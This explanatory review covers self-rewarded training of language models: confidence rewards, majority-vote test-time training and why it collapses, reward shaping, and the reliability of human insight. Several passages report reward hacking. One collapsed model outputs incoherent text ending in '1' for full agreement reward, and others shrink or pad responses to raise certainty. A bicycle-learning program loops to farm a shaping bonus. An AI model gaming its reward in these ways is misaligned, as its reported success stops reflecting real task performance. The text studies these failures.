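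The result is sharpening, in which the model concentrates its probability for each question on the answers it already favoured. He and colleagues show mathematically that rewards based on self-certainty, entropy and response probability all have this effect. Sharpening improves accuracy on questions where the model's more confident answers tend to be right. Where they tend to be wrong, GRPO reinforces the mistake just as strongly, even when the model's overall confidence is low. *DE-Venus* (2026), which presents a training framework with several of these confidence measures as interchangeable options, warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

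The human rule would not work better for a language model, because it would reinforce wrong answers to easy questions and discourage right answers to hard ones. The rule can work in perception because what people learn from clear patterns also helps them judge faint ones.

### Training on code

Programs are a harder test for confidence rewards than short mathematical answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (June 2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, systematically compared confidence rewards with rewards from test results. They trained five copies of a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 6,753 programming problems. One copy learned from test results. The other four each learned from a different confidence measure: self-certainty, negative entropy, the average log-probability per token, or the gap between the top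 two tokens over the whole response.

The confidence rewards worked well at first. On a set of LiveCodeBench problems, the model trained with the entropy reward reached 16.6% after 30 updates, while the one trained on test results reached 15.4% after 100. But scores stopped improving with all four confidence rewards, and the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by update 200.

The clearest change was that responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by update 100, compared with about 5,300 under training on test results. Words associated with reasoning became less than half as common. A long chain of thought has many points where it expresses doubt or turns to an alternative, and the next token is hard to predict there. Leaving out those points raises average certainty even if they were needed to solve the problem. In some other runs, the entropy reward instead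 made responses grow almost to the 8,192-token limit.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether training on confidence first would help later training on test results. After 50 updates with self-certainty and 40 with test results, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as with test results throughout. When training on test results began after 105 self-certainty updates, the model reached only 12.0%. A short warm-up can therefore reduce the number of updates that need tests, but it did not raise the final score. Zhao and colleagues had found a benefit in mathematics, where one pass through the data with self-certainty and one with correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers.

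Qwen3-4B was an exception. It solved 41.5% of the same LiveCodeBench problems after training on self-certainty, compared with 34.6% after training on test results, and it kept this lead until the run ended at update 105. On a newer set of problems, the two rewards led to nearly equal scores, 26.3% with self-certainty and 26.5% with test results. Jin and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of confidence rewards, but size alone cannot explain the result, because a 7B coding model did worse with every confidence reward than with test results.

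The comparison with random rewards is the most damaging result for confidence as a reward. When Jin and colleagues allowed the 1.5B model longer responses, it scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward and 18.5% with rewards based on test results. For the 7B model, random rewards did about as well as confidence. Qwen3-4B had no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of its exceptional result came from self-certainty.

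### Beyond average certainty

Two methods from 2026 try to make internal scores more reliable. In May, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, proposed VIGOR. It scores a response by how strongly the model's weights would change if the model trained on that response. The score is

*S* = −√*T* × ‖*g*‖

where *T* is the number of tokens in the response and ‖*g*‖ is the size of the gradient, the weight change that training would call for. Smaller changes earn more.

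This measure is close to confidence, because training a model on text it already rates as likely changes it little. In the four-token example, the model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. Training on the token with a probability of 0.97 would produce a signal on those scores with a strength of only 0.03, compared with 0.71 for either side of the coin flip. VIGOR therefore ranks the two cases in the same order as entropy does.

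The factor √*T* corrects for length. In a long response, the gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so the average gradient shrinks from about 180 at 250 tokens to about 90 at 1,000. Multiplying by √*T* gives nearly the same number at both lengths. Without this correction, the 3B model's responses kept getting longer, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.08%. VIGOR then ranks the eight responses to a question by score and gives them evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.

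The ranking contained information about correctness. After ten updates, the top-ranked response was right 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 52.7%. After twenty, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the gap had halved. With a 7B Qwen model, VIGOR averaged 69.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 66.5% for Intuitor and 67.1% for training on correct answers. With a 3B model trained on programming problems, Intuitor scored 25.4% on code and VIGOR scored 23.6%.

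VIGOR's advantage did not hold up well in a later comparison. Lu, Yang and colleagues tested it in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026), using three small models and 12 sets of mathematical and scientific questions. For Intuitor and VIGOR, they tested the version from whichever point in training gave the best results on separate questions, which hides any later decline. For their own method, SIF, they tested the final version.

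| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| VIGOR | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The choice of version mattered because two of the three models fell to zero accuracy as Intuitor training continued. Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging self-certainty across a response was part of the problem, since a few stretches of very predictable text can raise the average despite low certainty elsewhere. To test this, they sorted each response's tokens by self-certainty and trained separate models, each rewarded for the average within a different band. Rewarding the most certain tenth brought rapid gains that later largely disappeared, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement.

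SIF therefore compares responses at several levels of certainty, from their most certain tokens to their least certain. One response beats another only if it is more certain at enough of these levels. A response earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other responses to the question. Adding an easy, already solved problem should help less under this rule, because the uncertain tokens in the original answer remain.

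On both Qwen models, SIF scored higher than training on correct answers. A model's certainty seems unlikely to contain more information about the right answers than the answers themselves, so the difference probably reflects how well each method suited the training settings. The comparison also did not include random rewards, and the largest gain was in a model from the Qwen2.5-Math family, in which random rewards had already worked remarkably well.

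## Rewarding agreement with oneself, and why self-rewarded training collapses

It takes a set of responses to show how often a model reaches the same answer through different chains of thought. If a model answers a question 64 times and 40 of the responses end in 12, its probability of answering 12 is probably around 62.5%. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, presents a method that rewards a model for this kind of agreement with itself.

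### The majority-vote reward

The method works like RLVR, except that it uses the model's most frequent answer to each question as the label instead of a reference answer. It needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

"Test-time" means the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. *TTRL* reports that this works nearly as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers.

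Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself assumes that agreement indicates correctness, which holds when the model's errors are spread across many different answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 5% chance of giving each of 12 wrong ones. A single response is right 40% of the time, but the most common answer among 64 responses is almost always right. If a common misunderstanding instead gives one wrong answer a 45% chance, that answer will usually be the most common, and sampling more responses makes this more likely.

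A mistaken vote can still produce some correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight responses give 15 three times, 12 twice and three other wrong answers once each. The most common answer, 15, becomes the label, so the three responses ending in 15 wrongly earn 1 and the two ending in 12 wrongly earn 0. The remaining three responses earn 0, as they should. The share of correct rewards, which He and colleagues call the reward accuracy, is therefore 3/8. It falls to zero if every response ends in the same wrong answer.

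### How repeated voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues worked out what an ideal update would do with this reward. Training increases the average reward but pays a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the policy at the start of the round. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the majority answer, this means

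*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = e^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is its probability before the update and *p*′ its probability afterwards. The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a constant factor in each round. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72.

Suppose the most common answer is wrong and starts at 0.40, while the right answer starts at 0.35.

| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | All other answers |
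|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. The right answer was almost as common as the wrong one at the start, but the second most common answer earns no more than an answer that appeared once. If the right answer had started at 40% instead, the same process would have raised accuracy to 93%.

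The paper's convergence theorem states that the probability of the original majority answer approaches 1. It assumes that this answer wins every later vote and that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the ideal policy. The penalty must also be measured against the latest policy. If it were always measured against the original model, the process in the table would stop at 0.64. Most of the paper's experiments used no penalty, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed.

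The assumption about the vote is reasonable only with many responses. With eight responses, the right answer in the example would get more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time. He and colleagues checked the theorem using 1,024 responses to each of four problems. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% after the first update to more than 98% after 50 updates. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that majority voting drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right.

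Sharpening each question separately would not necessarily lower average accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 questions like the one above. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most likely one, with probability 0.40. On the other 40, it is second, with probability 0.35. Average accuracy starts at 38%, reaches 57% after three rounds and levels off at 60%, which is the accuracy of the original majority vote. Experiments have found accuracy both above and below this range. *TTRL* reports that training can exceed the accuracy of the original vote, and longer training has driven accuracy far below its starting point. To explain either result, a theory has to include how training on one question changes the answers to others.

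### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked as well as or slightly better than a reward for correct answers. Then accuracy began to fall while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, the researchers varied four settings for each of five internal rewards. Nearly every combination eventually failed. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

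More responses per question should make the vote more reliable, but the model collapsed within 180 updates with 32 responses and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted for the whole pass. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights became unstable sooner than the one with 1.7 billion. A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

The five rewards also failed in different ways.

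| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Negative entropy | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Average log-probability per token | Responses filled up with repetition |

Majority voting and self-certainty were the most durable rewards, and neither collapsed within one pass. Majority voting compares only final answers, so a model can't raise this reward by padding or shortening its text.

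Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per update, with 32 responses to each. On two easier training sets, the majority-vote reward matched the best results from training on correct answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell. The peak was roughly three-quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached. Training on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes also led to collapse. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

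At its best, the 7B model scored about twice as high as before training. It's unclear how much of that gain came from the votes, because random rewards also greatly improve this model. After 1,200 updates, the model had collapsed and answered every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1. Because its answers to each question always agreed, it earned the maximum reward without having to solve any of them.

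In some cases, the reasoning remains correct and only the final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 updates on science problems. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar in one response, and derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in another. But it gave 0 as the final answer to both problems and received the full reward each time.

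*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored about the same on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after collapsing under majority-vote rewards. Collapse under self-certainty or entropy rewards affected those scores differently, because the model's probabilities had become concentrated on a few tokens. The paper suggests that majority voting mainly corrupts what the model puts in the answer box, but the incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues saw indicates that the damage can spread if training continues.

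He and colleagues also found that running models to collapse could help developers choose which one to train. They trained seven models with the majority-vote reward and noted when reward accuracy fell below 1%. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. Running all seven to collapse took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training. The paper says that this test requires no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy, as the paper defines it, does require them.

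### Training on one problem, or a few

To study the effect on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with 100 updates per problem. The reward was the average log-probability per token. For 22 of the 25, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong, and training only made the model more certain of it. Two problems changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome largely depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

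Training on one problem nevertheless affected others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest reward usually went to a wrong response, and trained the model on each one alone. In every case, it learned to solve two other problems. Both had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the model's more confident responses to them already tended to be correct. The result shows that sharpening can carry over to other problems, but it does not show that sharpening usually helps.

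A larger test used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its responses. After the first 100 updates, none of the votes was right, but accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems still improved. He and colleagues attribute this improvement to the same carry-over. More general habits, such as finishing in the required format, may also have contributed, since Qwen models can improve even when training rewards a particular wrong answer.

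Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. The researchers drew subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 updates. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In three repeats of the experiment, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. Seeing the same problems many times can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

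He et al. suggest that the model adapts to a few problems through small, local changes but has to change its general behaviour to agree with itself on many. As they expected, the model moved about twice as far from its original policy with 512 problems as with 32. Shafayat et al. offer a compatible explanation for their own stable runs on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, which is that learning stops once all the responses to each problem agree, because no differences in reward remain.

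Test-time training on a small set is therefore fairly safe, but it may not improve the model much. Shafayat and colleagues found only limited gains over taking a majority vote among the untrained model's answers. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, using either majority votes or correct answers. Agreement among the model's answers grew much faster with majority votes, but this didn't make the model more accurate.

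### How stable are confidence rewards?

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three confidence rewards and left majority voting for later work. They trained models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, sampling eight responses to each of 128 problems per update. The table shows what percentage of MATH-500 problems some of the models solved as training continued.

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
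|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
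| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

According to the paper's summary, models improve until about the twentieth update and then decline, eventually to below their starting point. This describes the self-certainty results on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B well. It doesn't describe the mathematics model, which kept improving, or the two Qwen3 models trained with the entropy reward, which were still far above their starting scores after 80 updates. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, training with the entropy reward broke down completely before the fortieth update. The model already trained to follow instructions got worse from the beginning.

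Zhang and colleagues also examined where the early gains came from. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 291 MATH-500 problems but put only 260 of those answers in the required format. After 20 updates with self-certainty, it correctly answered 289, with 288 in the required format, so the gain came entirely from better formatting. After 40 updates, the number of correct answers had fallen. The paper's text gives it as 235, but the detailed breakdown adds up to 261, which also fits the 52.6% accuracy in the table.

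The researchers attribute both the rise and the fall to the loss of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which confidence rewards discourage. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B sometimes reached a correct answer and then kept rechecking until it ran out of space. Using fewer of these words helped it finish. But after 80 updates with the entropy reward, the model made an error that one more check might have caught. In a polynomial problem, it collected the correct terms, 5*x* + 7*x* − 12*x* − 8*x* − 5*x*, added them up as −5*x* instead of −13*x*, and stopped.

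These results are hard to reconcile with the stable training that Zhao, Kang and colleagues reported for Intuitor. Both groups used the same 3B model, training problems, reward and number of problems per update. With 128 problems per update, a pass through the data takes about 59 updates, and the decline in *No Free Lunch* was visible by update 40, so a shorter training run is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

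Differences in settings are a more likely explanation, since Intuitor's larger models also needed different settings to become stable. He et al. found self-certainty unusually robust to changes in settings. Of their five rewards, it was the only one for which a penalty on drift prevented collapse, though with smaller gains. Other groups also saw Intuitor's accuracy fall in longer runs, so its reported stability probably holds only for certain settings and lengths of training.

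### Why many questions can collapse onto one answer

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to unrelated questions, or why this happens only when there are many of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the questions influence one another through shared parameters.

The simplest version of the theory has questions with two possible answers, plus and minus, and a vote among three responses. Let *p* be the probability of plus. With GRPO, a unanimous vote teaches nothing. A two-to-one vote for plus occurs with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and one for minus with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The difference is 3*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), so the average push toward plus is proportional to

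*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

which Ding calls the drift. It is zero at *p* = 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Each question therefore moves toward whichever answer it already favours. The push is strongest at *p* = 0.79, where *F* is about 0.096, and then fades as the votes become unanimous.

Now suppose that the model's tendency to answer plus on a given question depends on two quantities:

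*z* = *u* + λ*v*

Here *z* is the log-odds of plus, *u* is specific to that question, and *v* is shared by all questions. In a language model, *v* could be a general preference for a certain number or format. The constant λ sets how strongly *v* affects the answer to each question.

If half the questions lean toward plus with *p* = 0.60 and half toward minus with *p* = 0.40, their drifts are +0.048 and −0.048, and their effects on *v* cancel. But training is noisy. If chance moves *v* slightly toward plus, so that the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.42, the drifts become +0.057 and −0.039. Their average, +0.009, pushes *v* further toward plus.

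The opposite happens on questions where the model strongly favors one answer. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, a nudge of the same size toward plus produces an average push back toward minus. The effect reverses at probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21, and training amplifies a shared bias only when the probabilities fall between those values.

Collapse then depends on a race. Sharpening moves each question out of the undecided range, but in a larger training set each question comes up less often, so its own parameter *u* changes more slowly. The shared parameter *v* learns from every question in every update, and its speed doesn't depend on the size of the set. More questions therefore give a shared bias more time to grow. The critical number of questions is approximately

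*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(*F*\*/*F*₀))

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, *F*₀ is the strength of the drift at the starting level of confidence, and *F*\* is its maximum of 0.096. Above this number, all the questions end up with the same answer.

An effective value of 2.6 for ln(1/δ) fitted the model's simulations well. For λ = 0.1 and questions that start with 62% confidence, *F*₀ is 0.058 and the formula gives a critical number of about 510, compared with 536 in the simulations. In runs well above the threshold, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level. Runs in which every question started above 79% confidence never collapsed. The critical number happens to be near the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but this means little because Ding chose λ and did not measure it in a language model.

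Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to judge whether the sum of three digits was larger than the sum of three others. It collapsed more often when it had more training problems and when its starting answers were less certain. In another version, the network processed the two groups of digits in both orders and subtracted one result from the other. The subtraction cancels any constant preference for plus, and this version never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back made it collapse again. These results are good evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in that network.

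Predicting collapse in advance was much harder. The best method, based on measurements of the network before training, was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Prediction is hard partly because training changes how strongly the questions affect one another. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

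The theory also fits imperfectly with an earlier result from He and colleagues. According to Ding, taking more responses per question raises the critical number, which should make collapse less likely. But in the earlier study, models collapsed faster with 16 or 32 responses than with eight. Both could be true, since one concerns whether a model eventually collapses and the other how quickly, but no experiment has yet tested them together.

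### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to stop training before it collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their correct answers, and used them to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other tests was then close to its peak. This keeps the early gains, but it requires some correct answers and doesn't make longer training useful.

Another repair is to keep the labels constant during training. The same researchers had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on every problem and used the results as a permanent answer key. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes and reached about the same accuracy. Permanent labels pass the standard test, although many of them may be wrong. Unlike the frozen scorer that failed with Intuitor, they don't reward padding.

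Training can still fail when the labels are fixed. When He and colleagues fixed the votes and made 1,024 small updates on the same set of responses, the reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. Sampling new responses seems to matter as well as keeping the labels stable.

Choosing easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO that the untrained model found easiest, judged either by accuracy or by how strongly its answers agreed, which requires no correct answers. Training on either subset for three passes did not cause collapse, and accuracy was comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on these subsets. However, the reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so the model soon had little left to learn from, and longer training might still have caused collapse. Ding's theory also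 favours starting with questions the model answers confidently, but Ding did not test this.

Ding tested a bonus for keeping the model's answers varied across questions. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it stopped the network from giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network ended up giving a balanced mixture of plus and minus answers that was unrelated to the sums.

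Other proposals combine several signals. *Co-rewarding*, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), adds agreement across related questions and a slowly updated teacher model. In one version, a response earns a point for matching the vote on the original question and another for matching the vote on a rephrased one. The *Co-rewarding* experiments included Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights trained on MATH. Rephrasing should expose answers that depend on a question's wording, but it can't remove the model's incentive to agree with itself, because a model that answers 1 to every question would still earn both points.

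The survey also describes TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes estimating the reward from the whole distribution of answers, since a majority vote discards any information in the less common ones. These methods still need a way to tell reliable votes from unreliable ones, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the lack of a formal framework for this.

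*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence to the vote. A tool checks the model's responses, so a less common answer that passes the check can beat a popular wrong one. To the extent that the tool decides the result, the reward is external, and the model can no longer earn it just by agreeing with itself.

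## Expected success and the pleasure of insight

Majority votes and confidence scores apply to finished answers, but a thought can earn a reward earlier by making success look more likely. When a student who is stuck on a geometry problem notices two similar triangles, she starts to expect that she will solve it. That rise in expectation can strengthen her habit of looking for similar triangles.

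Dopamine neurons respond to cues as well as rewards, and a more general form of the reward prediction error covers both:

δ = *r* + *V*′ − *V*

*r* is any reward that arrives at that moment, *V* is the learner's estimate of future reward just before that moment, and *V*′ is the estimate just after. When a reward arrives and no more is coming, *V*′ is 0 and the formula reduces to *r* − *V*. When a thought changes the estimate but no reward arrives, *r* is 0 and the error is the change in the estimate, *V*′ − *V*.

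### How the errors add up

Suppose the student earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so her estimate is her probability of success. It starts at 0.30, and three thoughts change it before her teacher marks the answer.

| Event | Estimate afterwards | Prediction error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the problem | 0.30 | | |
| Thinks of drawing a diagonal | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
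| Sees that the diagonal misses the centre | 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Notices two similar triangles | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| Result, if the answer is right | 0 | +0.10 | +0.70 |
| Result, if the answer is wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

The estimate falls to 0 at the end because the problem is over and there is nothing left to expect. With *V*₀ for the first estimate, *V*₁ to *V*₃ for the estimates after each thought and *R* for the result, the errors add up as follows:

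(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + (*V*₃ − *V*₂) + (*R* − *V*₃) = *R* − *V*₀

Every estimate except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The student's total therefore depends only on the result and her first estimate, however hopeful she became along the way.

If nobody marks the answer, the last bracket is missing and the total is *V*₃ − *V*₀, or +0.60. She then gets a reward for becoming more hopeful, whether or not the triangles are similar. This is one way self-reward could lead to self-deception.

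A result also doesn't offset the +0.60 unless she gives up her last estimate. If she decides that the teacher made a mistake and still expects to get the mark with a probability of 0.90, the final error is 0 + 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, so the +0.60 remains.

Whether the final answer is right can also change the credit each thought receives. If a learner credits a thought with the sum of its own prediction error and all later ones, noticing the triangles receives 0.50 + 0.10 = +0.60 when the answer is right and 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40 when it is wrong. A learner that uses only the immediate error strengthens the thought by 0.50 in both cases and has to correct its estimate for next time.

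### Potential-based reward shaping

Engineers often add small rewards for progress because programs learn slowly from a single reward at the end. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for moving toward its goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. They proposed assigning every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and rewarding each move by

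*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a loop ends at the potential where it began, so a full lap earns nothing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. It also proves that any other kind of added bonus can change it, unless something more is known about the task.

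If the potential is the learner's own estimate of success, the ordinary reward plus the bonus equals the prediction error in the student's example. The total is *R* − *V*₀, and no thought can change *V*₀, so the learner still does best by getting the right answer. This guarantee holds only when the bonus is added to the real reward, because a learner that receives only the bonus does best by stopping when its estimate is highest.

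Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for several common algorithms, a learner that receives such a bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The learner therefore gets a head start from a good potential and can correct a bad one with experience. The 1999 proof assumed fixed potentials, whereas a learner's estimates change as it learns. According to *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that vary over time.

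### A reward at the moment of solution

People solve some problems gradually and others in a sudden "aha" moment, which psychologists call an insight. *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* notes that people feel steadily closer to the answer on problems they typically solve without insight, but feel little or no progress on problems that typically call for insight until shortly before the end. If expected success rises from 0.20 to 0.95 in five equal steps, each step produces an error of 0.15. If it rises all at once, the error is 0.75, so an insight should produce one large burst of reward.

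In *An insight-related neural reward signal*, Oh, Chesebrough and colleagues (2020) looked for such a burst. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while volunteers solved anagrams and reported after each solution whether it had come suddenly or through deliberate steps. Sudden solutions came with a burst of fast gamma waves over the prefrontal cortex about 500 milliseconds before the volunteer pressed the button. About 100 milliseconds later came a second burst, whose strength varied with the volunteers' self-rated sensitivity to rewards. This second burst came partly from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that also responds to food and addictive drugs.

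The second burst therefore came roughly 400 milliseconds before the button press, when no one could yet have told the volunteer that the word was right. Calling it a reward signal is an interpretation based on its location and its link to the questionnaire. *Illumination Onset*, a 2026 review, reports that stronger aha experiences activated the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, more than weaker ones did.

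The reward does not seem necessary for insight. Drexel University's *Aha! + Aaaah*, a summary of the anagram study, reports that only highly reward-sensitive people showed the second burst, but the others had nearly as many insights. It suggests that the reward motivates people to seek out more creative work. The experiment didn't follow the volunteers afterwards, so it can't show whether the burst strengthened anything.

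### How well the feeling tracks the truth

A feeling of insight would be a useful reward if it usually came with correct answers. Carola Salvi and colleagues tested this in 2016 with four experiments, each using 50 to 180 puzzles with a limit of 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* gives the example of finding one word that forms a compound with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). On these word puzzles, 94% of the answers that came by insight were right, compared with 78% of those that people worked out step by step. On visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%.

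Guessing explains part of the gap. In the last five seconds, 34% of answers to the word puzzles were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late errors came from people working step by step. Volunteers also classified their own solutions, and because an aha moment includes a feeling of certainty, they may have been more likely to call a solution an insight when they felt sure of it. Scientific American's *Can You Trust a Eureka Moment?* adds that the word experiment had only 38 participants and that real problems rarely have such clear answers.

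The advantage holds up in a larger sample. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* tested more than 400 people and found that 63% of insight answers to such word puzzles were right, compared with 38% of the others. On a second type of puzzle, the figures were 38% and 19%, so answers that came with an aha were twice as likely to be right, but most were still wrong. The feeling helps somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, but people who take it as proof will be overconfident. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, also cite earlier work by Metcalfe in which people often felt very close to a solution just before giving a plausible wrong answer.

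Experimenters can produce such errors deliberately. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had 150 students study lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram in each set was a lure. For the gardening words, the solution was ENDANGER, but the researchers had arranged the letters to look like GARDENER. Students reported an aha moment with a wrong answer on 37% of the lures and on 7 to 9% of the other anagrams.

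Lures were also harder, which gave students more chances to be wrong. But the published averages imply that even among the anagrams they failed to solve, students had false insights on about 44% of lures and 14% of anagrams of random words. The false insights felt almost as strong as the true ones, averaging 5.81 compared with 6.12 on a ten-point scale.

The aha from solving a puzzle can even make a separate claim seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, gave 300 people statements with one word scrambled, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Each person saw 26 statements, half of them false, and had 20 seconds to unscramble each word before rating how true the statement was (Warren 2019, *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*). People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution came with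 an aha (an effect of 0.63 standard deviations). This happened with both true and false statements.

A much larger follow-up found a smaller effect. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, 2022) recruited two samples of 1,500 people and used claims that nobody can settle, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". In the first sample, claims with an aha moment averaged 7.21 on a 12-point truth scale and claims without one averaged 6.35, an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The second sample gave almost the same result.

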